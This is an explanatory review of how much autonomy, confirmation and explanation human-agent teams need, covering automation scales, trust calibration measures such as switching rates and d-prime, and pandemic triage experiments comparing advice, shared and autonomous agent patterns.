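# How much autonomy and explanation human-agent teams need, and how this varies by domain

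## Autonomy, confirmation, explanation and calibrated trust

A human-agent team is at least one person and one agent who depend on each other to finish a shared task. An agent is software or a robot that can choose and carry out actions towards a goal, such as an autopilot, a triage program, a search robot or an assistant built on a language model. Older research mostly uses the word automation, which the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003) defines as a device or system doing independently what a person used to do. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 empirical papers from the newer literature, dated 2007 to 2024. Much of the research, old and new, concerns how much the agent should decide alone and how much it should tell the people who work with it.

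Software that monitors the pressure in a chemical reactor may calculate that a relief valve should open. Its designers have at least four options for what happens next. The software can advise the operator to open the valve, prepare the action and wait for approval, announce that the valve will open in thirty seconds unless the operator vetoes it, or open the valve and report afterwards. The operator's job is very different in each case, even though the calculation may be identical.

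Designers can vary autonomy, confirmation, override, transparency and explanation separately. Autonomy is how much an agent may decide and do without a person's decision or approval. Confirmation is a person's approval of a plan or action before it takes effect, and override is a person's power to stop or change what the agent has decided. The thirty-second countdown gives the operator an override without requiring confirmation. Transparency is information about what the agent is doing, perceives or expects, such as a display showing the pressure and the state of the valve. Even a very transparent agent may not offer explanations, which are information about why it decided or advised as it did, such as a message that the pressure is rising faster than the cooling system can offset.

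A team design pattern is a reusable description of who in a team decides, who advises and who explains. The right pattern depends partly on interdependence, which is how much team members need each other's actions or information to do their own part. If the operator's next step depends on whether the valve is open, an agent that opens it without telling the operator creates a problem, even if opening it was the correct decision.

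### Scales of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed the best-known scale in 1978 while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) recounts how they built its ten levels by assigning a few verbs (gets, selects, starts, approves, tells) to either the person or the computer. In the form that later researchers usually quote, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers all the options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto, and at level 7 it acts and must then inform the person. At the remaining levels it acts and reports only on request (8), only if it decides to (9), or never (10). The reactor's four options are levels 4 to 7. Recent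 proposals for language-model agents use similar scales.

However, a single number describes a whole system only crudely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The reactor software might read thousands of sensors and forecast the pressure with no human help, yet leave the choice of action entirely to the operator. Its automation would then be high at the first two stages and low at the third. Cruise control in a car has nearly the reverse profile, since the driver picks the speed and the car holds it. Describing both systems as "partly automated" leaves out almost everything about what the person still has to do.

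### What more autonomy buys, and what it costs

When an autonomous agent is right, it saves time and reduces workload, the mental and physical demand of a task. The usual concern is that people lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Someone who no longer makes the decisions has less reason to monitor the situation, so when the agent fails, that person has to work out what is happening before responding. Human-factors researchers call this being out of the loop. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats wrongly set. The crew relied on a warning system to catch that mistake, but the system failed and nobody checked by hand.

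The same two researchers tested the trade-off in a laboratory with simulated automation. Thirty university students watched boxes of different colours and sizes drift towards the centre of a screen and tried to eliminate them before they arrived. More boxes appeared than anyone could clear, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers varied who monitored the screen, who generated options, who selected one and who implemented it, which gave ten levels of automation. In some trials the automation failed without warning and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In others the researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked the student about the state of the task.

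Students cleared the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry it out. One such level was "batch processing", in which the student queued up boxes and the computer worked through the queue. But batch processing was also one of the two worst levels for recovering from a computer failure. Students took longer to regain control and then cleared fewer boxes. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to students planning ahead and no longer watching what was currently happening.

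*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer took over the selection of options. The difference in awareness appeared only on questions about comprehension, such as which tasks had priority. At the level called "automated decision making", where the computer made the selection, students understood the task comparatively well but still recovered badly. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that autonomy can slow recovery but poor evidence that it does so by eroding awareness, although people often cite it for both.

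A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments came closer to the standard view. More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less consistently, lower workload, but also with worse performance after a failure and some loss of awareness. Performance after a failure suffered most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Most participants were students, which is a weakness. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that this conclusion was too strong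 given the limits of the study's design. Neither side has settled how far the effect applies to experts at their real jobs.

Driving research suggests that results on awareness are mixed partly because people use the attention that autonomy frees in different ways, which could matter as much as the level of autonomy. A review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that awareness deteriorates relative to manual driving when drivers take up other tasks. A highly automated car lets drivers do this, whereas adaptive cruise control still requires them to watch the road. Endsley and Kaber's students had nothing else to do, and may have spent their spare effort on understanding the screen. People may also misjudge their own awareness. In a simulator study from Macquarie University, which Downes (2025) describes in *Research shows vehicle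 automation can leave drivers at risk*, drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than those driving manually.

Giving an agent a small role does not guarantee that people will rely on it appropriately. In a simulated air traffic control task, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) paired a modest aid, which highlighted aircraft that might conflict, with more extensive automation. Participants were worse at catching failures of the extensive automation when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they had come to depend on it to know where to look.

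It is unclear whether any of these findings apply to people using chatbots. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that generative AI automates all four stages at once, for anyone, on any subject. The classic effects were observed in trained operators working in bounded domains. With generative AI, they may persist, intensify or change form.

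### Trust that matches the agent

An override is useful only if the person knows when to use it. That depends largely on trust, which is the belief that the agent will perform well and the willingness to depend on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, which is what a person does with the agent's output. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

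Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the agent is. Too much trust tends to produce over-reliance, where the person accepts the agent's wrong output. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted until it ran aground. Too little trust tends to produce under-reliance, where the person rejects correct output, as when paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers. High trust is not itself a fault. In one experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

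A correct overall level of trust is not enough, because the agent's reliability varies. Lee and See add two properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between degrees of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments, so that the reactor operator might trust the software's pressure readings but doubt its forecasts during start-up. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) treats calibration as a decision the person makes anew in each case. A person who knows that the agent was 99% accurate in testing still does not know whether it is wrong in the present case, or whether this case resembles the test cases at all.

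Explanation ought to help here by giving the person something about the present case to compare with what they already know. Cancro and colleagues list several forms: similar past cases, the inputs that weighed most, or the change in an input that would have reversed the output. In one of their examples, a prediction that a defendant will reoffend would have been reversed if the defendant had been 29 instead of 26. A judge can then decide whether a three-year difference in age should carry so much weight.

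An explanation can also make people agree with an agent more often without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example, an agent is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a person accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The person has responded appropriately 80 times, with 70 correct acceptances and 10 correct rejections. If a fluent explanation is then added to every answer, the person might accept 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Trust has gone up, but the number of appropriate responses is still 80. If the explanations had exposed the errors, so that the person still accepted 78 right answers but only 4 wrong ones, the total would be 94. A rise in reported trust is therefore weak evidence that an explanation works.

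Cancro and colleagues cite one study in which confidence information affected participants' trust but explanations did not seem to. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons, because researchers use the same terms for different things. For example, "confidence" meant the agent's past success rate in that study, but in another it meant how closely the current case matched the training data.

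### How domains differ

A pattern of autonomy, confirmation and explanation that suits a reactor may be entirely unsuitable for film recommendations. Several theories of trust in automation predict that the domain matters, but Pak and colleagues (2017) noted in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that earlier studies had not compared domains within a single experiment. Comparing domains across separate studies therefore requires common terms. The six most important features are how serious an error would be, whether anyone can reverse it, time pressure, how easily a person can check the output, that person's expertise, and who is responsible for the result.

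The case for requiring confirmation before an agent acts is strongest when an error would be serious and impossible to undo, because an override afterwards would come too late. Cancro and colleagues contrast a bad film recommendation, which wastes an evening, with the Patriot missile system, whose operators trusted its targeting and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. When a mistake is easy to undo, it may be enough for the agent to act and then report what it did. Caution can also do harm. Cancro and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-trial detention would have fallen by 41.9%, with no increase in crime, if judges had agreed with an algorithm's predictions about which defendants would fail to appear in court.

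Time pressure limits how much a person can add. If the reactor valve must open within two seconds, waiting for approval effectively means leaving it shut. Approval also catches errors only when the person can tell a good output from a bad one with less effort than redoing the task. Expertise helps people do this, but it does not reliably make them more sceptical. Lee and See report a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

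Responsibility can override all the other considerations. Wang and colleagues argue that in health care and aviation, people must keep final authority for ethical and legal reasons, even over tasks an agent can perform alone. The considerations can also conflict. A reactor accident is serious and irreversible, which favours confirmation, but it may unfold too fast for anyone to confirm an action. The operator might then have to approve a rule in advance for when the valve may open automatically, and be responsible for that rule instead of each individual opening.

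## How trust calibration is measured

Deciding whether an agent should ask for approval or explain itself requires evidence about how people use its output. Researchers can ask people how much they trust the agent or how often they think it is right, count how often they follow it, check whether they follow it in the right cases, or record brain signals. These methods can give opposite results for the same person, so a claim that a design "improved trust calibration" could mean several different things.

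### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to ask people how much they trust the system. In a widely used questionnaire (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000), people rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Some statements express trust, for example that the system is reliable, and others express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. Many experimenters use a shorter questionnaire because a long one interrupts the task. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) used four statements, such as "I trust the AI agent on my team", after each round of the experiment.

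A questionnaire can reveal doubts that don't show in behaviour, as when someone follows an agent only because there is no time to do anything else. But there is no correct score to compare the answers with. If an operator gives an average rating of 5 out of 7 to an agent that is right 80% of the time, nobody can say whether 5 is too high. Researchers usually get round this by changing how trustworthy the agent is and seeing whether people respond. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as the typical test of appropriate trust, although researchers generally measure reliance in it instead of asking about trust.

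Measuring trust by questionnaire or by behaviour can give different results. In an experiment by Eloy and colleagues, 38 students worked in pairs with a scripted agent, using past crime data to place police resources on a map of Denver. The agent placed 12 pins per round, and the students could leave or move each one. Only in some rounds did the agent give reasons for its placements and show how certain it was. The experiment also varied the agent's reliability. Trust ratings fell by about 0.3 points when the agent gave no reasons, and by about the same when it was less reliable. The number of pins students left in place fell by only about a third of a pin in each case, and neither drop was statistically significant. An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect on behaviour, but the questionnaire results alone would have suggested a clearer effect.

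### Estimates of the agent's accuracy

A question with a numerical answer gets round the problem of scores that have no correct value. Researchers can ask how likely the agent is to be right next time and compare the answer with the truth:

Calibration error = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

A person who expects an agent to be right 90% of the time when it is right 80% of the time has an error of +10 points, which means too much trust. When errors are averaged across tasks, those in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, if an assistant is right 30% of the time at one task, 60% at a second and 90% at a third, and a user expects 60% at all three, the average error is zero, even though the user is 30 points too trusting at the first task and 30 points too sceptical at the third. Ignoring the signs before averaging gives 20 points, which better reflects how far off the user's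 expectations are.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied how people's estimates of an AI assistant's accuracy change as they work with it. They had 240 US adults work with one scripted assistant, which was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in varying orders, with ten rounds of each. In each round they either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

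Participants partly carried their estimates over from one task to the next. If one person ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another's, that person typically began the next task about 3 points higher (4 in an alternative analysis). The researchers treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark because the tasks are unrelated. This is debatable, since good performance at one task is some evidence of general ability, but a user who reasons this way will badly misjudge an assistant whose abilities are as uneven as this one's.

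Within each task, participants learned in the right direction but too slowly. To work out how fast they should have learned, the researchers asked them at the start what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. From the replies, the researchers calculated how firmly each person held the initial estimate, expressed as a number of imagined past observations, n. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate should move by (outcome − estimate) ÷ (n + 1) after the first answer, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who starts at 60% with n = 9 should move up by 0.4 ÷ 10, or 4 percentage points, after a right answer. In the main analysis, participants moved only 52% as far as they should have under this rule.

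Estimates also vary with a person's general willingness to trust automation. Before participants had seen the assistant do anything, each extra point on a five-point scale of this willingness went with an estimate 8.4 points higher. Participants then got immediate feedback after every answer. Users of real assistants often never find out whether an answer was right, so their estimates could easily be less accurate.

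*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) illustrates why the error in trust matters more than the amount of trust. In this computer simulation, which had no human participants, the scenario with an unreliable robot produced the highest trust score (73.2) and the lowest task success rate (33.4%). This result shows only what can happen under the model's assumptions. Subtracting a general trust score from a success rate also assumes the two are on the same scale. Asking directly about accuracy avoids this problem.

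### Acceptance and switching rates

A person with an accurate estimate may not act on it, so many researchers record behaviour instead. The acceptance rate, or agreement rate, is the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the agent's. It is easy to collect, and any tool that logs approvals of an agent's commands records a similar measure. However, it also counts cases in which the person would have given the same answer without help.

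Researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then let them revise it, to separate the advice's influence from coincidental agreement. Campagner et al. (2026) define the switching rate as the number of switches from disagreement to agreement divided by the number of initial disagreements. If a person initially disagrees with the agent in 30 cases and adopts its answer in 18 of them, the rate is 60%. The equivalent for numerical judgements is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved towards the advice divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. If a doctor first estimates a dose of 100 mg, sees advice of 140 mg and settles on 110 mg, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

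This two-step procedure is now standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found it in 20 of them. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who see it immediately, as they would in most real software. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) therefore made the procedure one of the variables in its experiment.

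A high switching rate is good only if the agent is right when it disagrees with the person, and the rate doesn't measure whether it is. Raees and Papangelis therefore classify agreement and switching as measures of reliance, and reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for measures that account for whether the advice was correct.

### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

Once researchers know which advice was right, they can calculate two error rates:

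Over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice

Under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Studies need to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, because someone who rejects all advice has an over-reliance rate of zero and someone who accepts all advice has an under-reliance rate of zero. If a study measured only over-reliance, a warning that made people suspicious of all advice would look like a success. Yet of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance.

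These rates still count agreement that the advice didn't cause. If a person and an agent independently make the same mistake, the person is counted as accepting wrong advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer et al., 2023) proposed two rates that exclude such cases by using the person's answer before seeing the advice. When the person was initially wrong and the agent was right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer. When the person was initially right and the agent was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer.

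For example, if a radiographer's first answer is wrong in 20 cases that the agent gets right, and the radiographer switches to the agent's answer in 15 of them, relative AI reliance is 75%. If the radiographer's first answer is right in 10 cases that the agent gets wrong, and the radiographer keeps that answer in 4 of them, relative self-reliance is 40%. The ideal is 100% on both measures.

An intervention can raise one rate and lower the other, and averaging the two can hide this trade-off. In an image-classification experiment with 126 people, *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* found that explanations shown with confidence scores made participants better at sticking to their own correct answers but worse at adopting the agent's correct ones.

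The main weakness of these rates is that they require the person's first answer and a known correct answer, and they exclude every case in which the person and the agent initially agreed, which may leave few cases. Outside the laboratory, there may be no agreed correct answer until much later, if ever. This is one reason to run controlled experiments, such as one that gave labour-ward nurses both good and deliberately bad advice.

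### Signal detection and a worked example

Two error rates are awkward to compare across designs when one rises and the other falls. Signal detection theory, which psychologists originally applied to tasks such as spotting faint signals in noise, separates two reasons why this might happen. People may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may simply have become more or less willing to accept advice of any kind. The measure of the first is sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

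d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A person who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever the acceptance rate.

Suppose that two people work through the same 100 yes-or-no cases, advised by an agent that is right in 80 of them. Rejecting the advice means choosing the opposite answer, so a person who rejects wrong advice gets the case right.

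| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Overall acceptance rate | 90% | 80% |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 68 |
| d′ | 1.12 | 0 |

An acceptance rate that matches an agent's reliability does not show that a person can tell the agent's good advice from its bad advice. Judged by that rate alone, Person B appears perfectly calibrated at 80%, and Person A appears to trust the agent too much. But B's decisions have no connection with whether the advice is right, and B made 12 fewer correct decisions than the 80 that accepting everything would have produced. A's ten rejections included six of the agent's errors, which was just enough to beat the agent working alone.

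A still accepts 70% of the wrong advice, and whether that is over-reliance depends on the stakes. Signal detection theory describes willingness to accept as a cutoff, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a cutoff "too lenient for the stakes". If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, A's cutoff is nearly ideal. No other cutoff with the same d′ would give more than about 82 correct decisions, under the theory's usual assumption of two bell curves with equal spread. If accepting wrong advice were ten times as harmful as rejecting right advice, A would need to be much stricter, accepting only about 32 pieces of right advice and 2 pieces of wrong advice. A would then make many more errors, but they would do less than half as much harm in total.

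When someone accepts all or none of the advice in a category, z becomes infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total, but it can mislead when the amounts of right and wrong advice differ. It gives a d′ of about 0.5 for a person who accepted all 100 items in the example, although that person did not distinguish right advice from wrong. Experiments therefore need a reasonable number of wrong items, which may make the agent look less reliable than it is in normal use.

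Researchers have also used the theory to measure trust itself. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains how this works with alarms. A baggage screener who takes an alarm seriously needs less visual evidence to open a bag when the alarm sounds and more when it stays silent. The larger the gap between these two amounts of evidence, the more weight the screener gives the alarm. Researchers can compare this gap with the best gap for the alarm's actual accuracy.

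An experiment on displaying uncertainty shows what d′ adds to an acceptance rate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer written in advance by a language model, gpt-4o-mini. Half the answers were right. One group saw no information about uncertainty, while the others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Participants could click links in the answer or search the web before deciding whether to accept it.

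Shading individual words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement with right answers rose from 82.7% to 88.6%, but agreement with wrong answers also rose, from 51.7% to 57.3%. Putting these group averages into the formula gives a d′ of about 0.9 without the shading and 1.0 with it. Participants became more willing to accept answers but hardly better at telling which ones to accept. With a single score for the whole answer, d′ was about 0.6, but the groups did not differ significantly in how strongly agreement depended on whether the answer was right.

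Scores for each step of the reasoning, by contrast, left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. Participants clicked on links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty, and searched the web in 24.7% instead of 34.2%. An acceptance rate would not have shown this change. The researchers suggest that the display let people judge reliability without consulting other sources. Accuracy was about 65% in both groups, so less checking would be an advantage if it saved effort. But participants were no faster, and they were less confident in their own answers.

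### Brain signals

All these measures require the person to answer questions or make a decision that someone can score. Researchers who want an agent to respond to changes in trust as they happen have looked for signals they can measure without either. Two methods are light enough to use while people work. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the scalp to track blood oxygen in the outer layers of the brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

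In the crime-map experiment, Eloy and colleagues compared fNIRS recordings from the 15 seconds before a student rejected one of the agent's pins by moving it with recordings from similar periods before the student left a pin alone. Activity in the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex, an area linked to judging other people's intentions, was higher before rejections. The difference was significant when the agent explained itself and when it was reliable, but not in every condition. The same area was also more active when the agent gave explanations, so high activity there could mean that someone is about to reject the advice or is just thinking about the reasons for it.

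Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, tried to predict trust from moment to moment using EEG. Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that stacked coloured cubes on a rack in a scenario set aboard the International Space Station. The arm's accuracy switched between 90% and 30%, and students moved a slider whenever their trust changed. The researchers built a separate model for each student. Synchronised activity between brain regions usually predicted the slider's position better than signal strength in each region, although the improvement ranged from a few per cent for some students to more than 50% for one.

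This is some way from a usable trust meter. The models were trained on randomly chosen moments and tested on others from the same session, which may differ only slightly. They have not been shown to work on another day, on another task or for another person. They also did worst for students who reported larger and more frequent changes in trust, for whom a live measure would be most useful. Both studies still needed a conventional measure to interpret the brain data, a slider in one and moved pins in the other.

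### Does stated trust predict reliance and performance?

Stated trust predicts reliance only moderately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between scores on a trust questionnaire and how often people followed an AI system's advice, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some of the remaining variation comes from people's confidence in their own ability. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, the odds that people let the assistant answer rose by about 21% with each 10-point increase in their estimate of its accuracy and fell by about 14% with each 10-point increase in their confidence in themselves.

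A moderate link between stated trust and behavior can still be useful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that adapting an assistant's explanations to the user's current level of trust cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. However, stated trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do. Participants in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues expressed similar confidence in the model whichever display they saw, even though one display sharply reduced their checking. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar gap in a 1994 study, where information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

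Calibrated trust is also not enough for good team performance. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) notes that many studies have calibrated people's trust or reliance without improving their final decisions. This can happen when people, like Person B, match the agent's reliability on average but accept its advice in the wrong cases. It can also happen when people recognise bad advice but have nothing better to replace it with.

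This second problem did not arise in the yes-or-no example, because rejecting a wrong answer always produced the right one. Suppose instead that each case has five possible answers, as when a nurse assigns a patient to one of five levels of urgency. Person A again accepts 76 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, but finds the correct alternative in only 3 of those 6. A now makes 79 correct decisions, one fewer than the agent would have made alone, although A's acceptance rates and d′ are unchanged.

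## Hospital triage and diagnosis: who decides and who signs off

Health regulations generally require a licensed professional to be responsible for a diagnosis or treatment, even if software contributed to it. A hospital can meet that requirement by having a doctor approve everything an agent proposes. But if the doctor has no time to examine the proposals, or accepts them out of habit, the doctor is responsible for decisions without having much influence over them. Researchers use the term "meaningful human control" for a stricter arrangement in which the responsible person can steer what the agent does.

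The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons and has no agreed definition. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) draws on two. The first, from a NATO research group, requires that people can make informed choices early enough to affect the outcome. The second, from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, requires that the system respond to people's moral reasons, and that its actions trace back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of those actions. Neither definition requires a person to approve every decision, so a doctor who instructs an agent well beforehand might have meaningful control over it, much as a reactor operator might approve a rule in advance for opening a valve.

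### Three patterns for pandemic triage

Van der Waa and colleagues compared instructing an agent in advance with involving people more closely in its decisions. In November 2020, seven health professionals in the Netherlands sorted simulated patients during a pandemic. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. They had to send each patient to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home, based on the patient's symptoms, fitness, age, occupation and family situation. The hospital had too few beds for everyone, so the medical guidelines did not always settle who should get one. Patients also got sicker while they waited for a decision.

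Each professional handled 16 patients alone, then 16 new ones under each of three team design patterns. All the agents followed simple scripted rules.

In the advice pattern, the agent recommended a level of care and showed the patient's chance of survival under each option, but the professional made every decision. Under shared allocation, the agent decided for routine patients and referred those who raised a moral problem to the professional, such as two patients with equal claims to the last bed. The professional could overrule this division. In the autonomous pattern, the agent decided everything, using values the professional had stated beforehand. The professional could watch and ask for explanations but could not override decisions. After a bad decision, the professional could only change the instructions before a later round.

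In the last two patterns, the agent gave each patient a score:

Score = severity of symptoms + adjustment for stated priorities

A patient's score started at 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms and 1 for mild symptoms. The professional had stated in a questionnaire whether age, occupation, gender and having children should affect a patient's priority, and in which direction. Patients gained 0.25 for each stated priority they matched and lost 0.25 for each one they did not. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, 1.5 up to 2.5 meant the ward, and anything lower meant home.

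Suppose a professional prioritizes people under 60 and medical workers, and has no preference about gender or children. A 45-year-old nurse with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and goes to intensive care. A 70-year-old shopkeeper with the same symptoms scores 2 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.5 and goes to the ward.

The priorities could outweigh the symptoms. If the professional had stated a preference on all four questions, a patient with average symptoms who matched all four preferences would score 3, while a patient with severe symptoms who matched none would score 2. The agent would send the less sick patient to intensive care and the sicker one to the ward. The professional may not have intended that when answering four short questions, which casts doubt on the idea that instructing an agent beforehand amounts to controlling it.

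### Three kinds of explanation

The agents could explain themselves in three ways. One is a confidence explanation, in which the agent states how sure it is and, ideally, why. The simplest version gives how often the agent was right in similar past cases and is quick to read.

A feature attribution lists the features that most influenced the decision. For the nurse in the example, it might show average symptoms, age and occupation. The list can expose a bias, such as a preference for married patients that the guidelines forbid. But it does not explain why a feature mattered, and van der Waa and colleagues cite research showing that such lists can be unreliable or misleading.

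A contrastive explanation explains why the agent made one decision rather than another, such as choosing the ward instead of intensive care. It can be short because it covers only what separates the two options, but the agent has to identify which alternative the person has in mind. When a doctor is about to reject the agent's advice, the alternative is whatever the doctor has chosen. It is harder to identify when someone only asks "why?".

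The researchers therefore matched the explanations to the patterns. The advice pattern used all three kinds. Under shared allocation, contrastive explanations showed why a patient was assigned to the agent or the professional, and feature attributions explained the agent's intended decisions. The autonomous pattern relied on feature attributions because people can read them quickly.

### What the professionals reported

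Five of the seven ranked the advice pattern first, mainly because it left them in complete control. (Elsewhere the paper reports that three preferred it outright and two wanted it combined with shared allocation. These may be the same five.) Six ranked the autonomous pattern last. The seventh favoured it, but only if the person could overrule the agent.

Shared allocation felt faster, and everyone liked being able to change who handled which patient. But five professionals found it hard to keep an overview. Their work still depended on the agent's, because its decisions used up beds that they might need for their own patients, so they felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well. The others felt less pressure because they had seen the agent follow their stated values and were content to rely on it.

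The professionals felt more responsible for patients' well-being with advice than with shared allocation (average agreement of 4.58 versus 4.16 on a five-point scale). This difference is weak evidence on its own, because a technical problem kept one person out of the shared-allocation round, and among six people a gap that size means only two or three answering one point lower. The interviews are consistent with it, though. People felt least responsible in the autonomous pattern, and one said they did not feel part of a team because they played no role in the decisions. Nobody saw stating their values beforehand as a form of control, even when they thought the agent had followed those values.

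Afterwards, all seven called the explanations useful, but they had read few of them. Most blamed time pressure. One professional said that in the autonomous pattern, reading one explanation meant missing the decisions about three other patients. Several wanted pictures instead of text. Under shared allocation, five missed having the survival figures from the advice pattern. They had treated these figures as an explanation, although the researchers had not designed them as one.

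Time pressure may not be the only reason. In the advice pattern, many professionals thought they should change their decision when it differed from the agent's advice. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors generally decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". The advice actually came from ten people without medical expertise, whom the researchers had asked to assign care as if beds were unlimited. Explanations are meant to help people notice misplaced trust, but people who already trust the agent have little reason to read them.

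The experiment cannot show whether this trust led to worse decisions, because the researchers studied how the professionals experienced each pattern and did not score their choices. Everyone also met the patterns in the same order and had sorted up to 48 patients before reaching the autonomous one, so fatigue or practice could have affected their views of it. Because that pattern both gave the agent every decision and removed the override, it is unclear which change the professionals disliked. The condition set by the seventh professional suggests that an autonomous agent with an override might have been better received.

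### A test with more participants

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up run in February 2021, in which 21 people without medical training did a similar simulation. They had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. Everyone again began alone, but then worked with the three patterns in random order, which fixed the earlier problem of order. The follow-up also added measures of performance, and an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged which decisions complied with the guidelines.

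Across all conditions, only 54% of decisions complied, partly because there were too few beds for full compliance. Compliance was highest with shared allocation, followed by advice. It was lower with the autonomous agent, which did not do significantly better than participants working alone. More simulated patients also survived with advice and shared allocation than with the autonomous agent.

Despite these results, participants' ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly between the patterns, and neither did their satisfaction with the decisions. With 21 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also suspect that one of their questions was ambiguous, since a person could think an agent had distributed care well without having had any say in it. Even so, asking people whether they feel in control seems a poor way to tell whether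 they are improving the outcome. The clearest difference in how participants felt was that the autonomous agent relieved them of some of the moral burden of choosing.

The agent in this study scored patients by a fixed rule and assigned beds accordingly, whereas a person could look ahead and put a fairly fit patient on the ward to keep an intensive care bed free for someone sicker. Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants did this, although their design could not confirm it. A more capable agent might plan ahead too, so the study does not show that autonomous agents are generally worse at triage.

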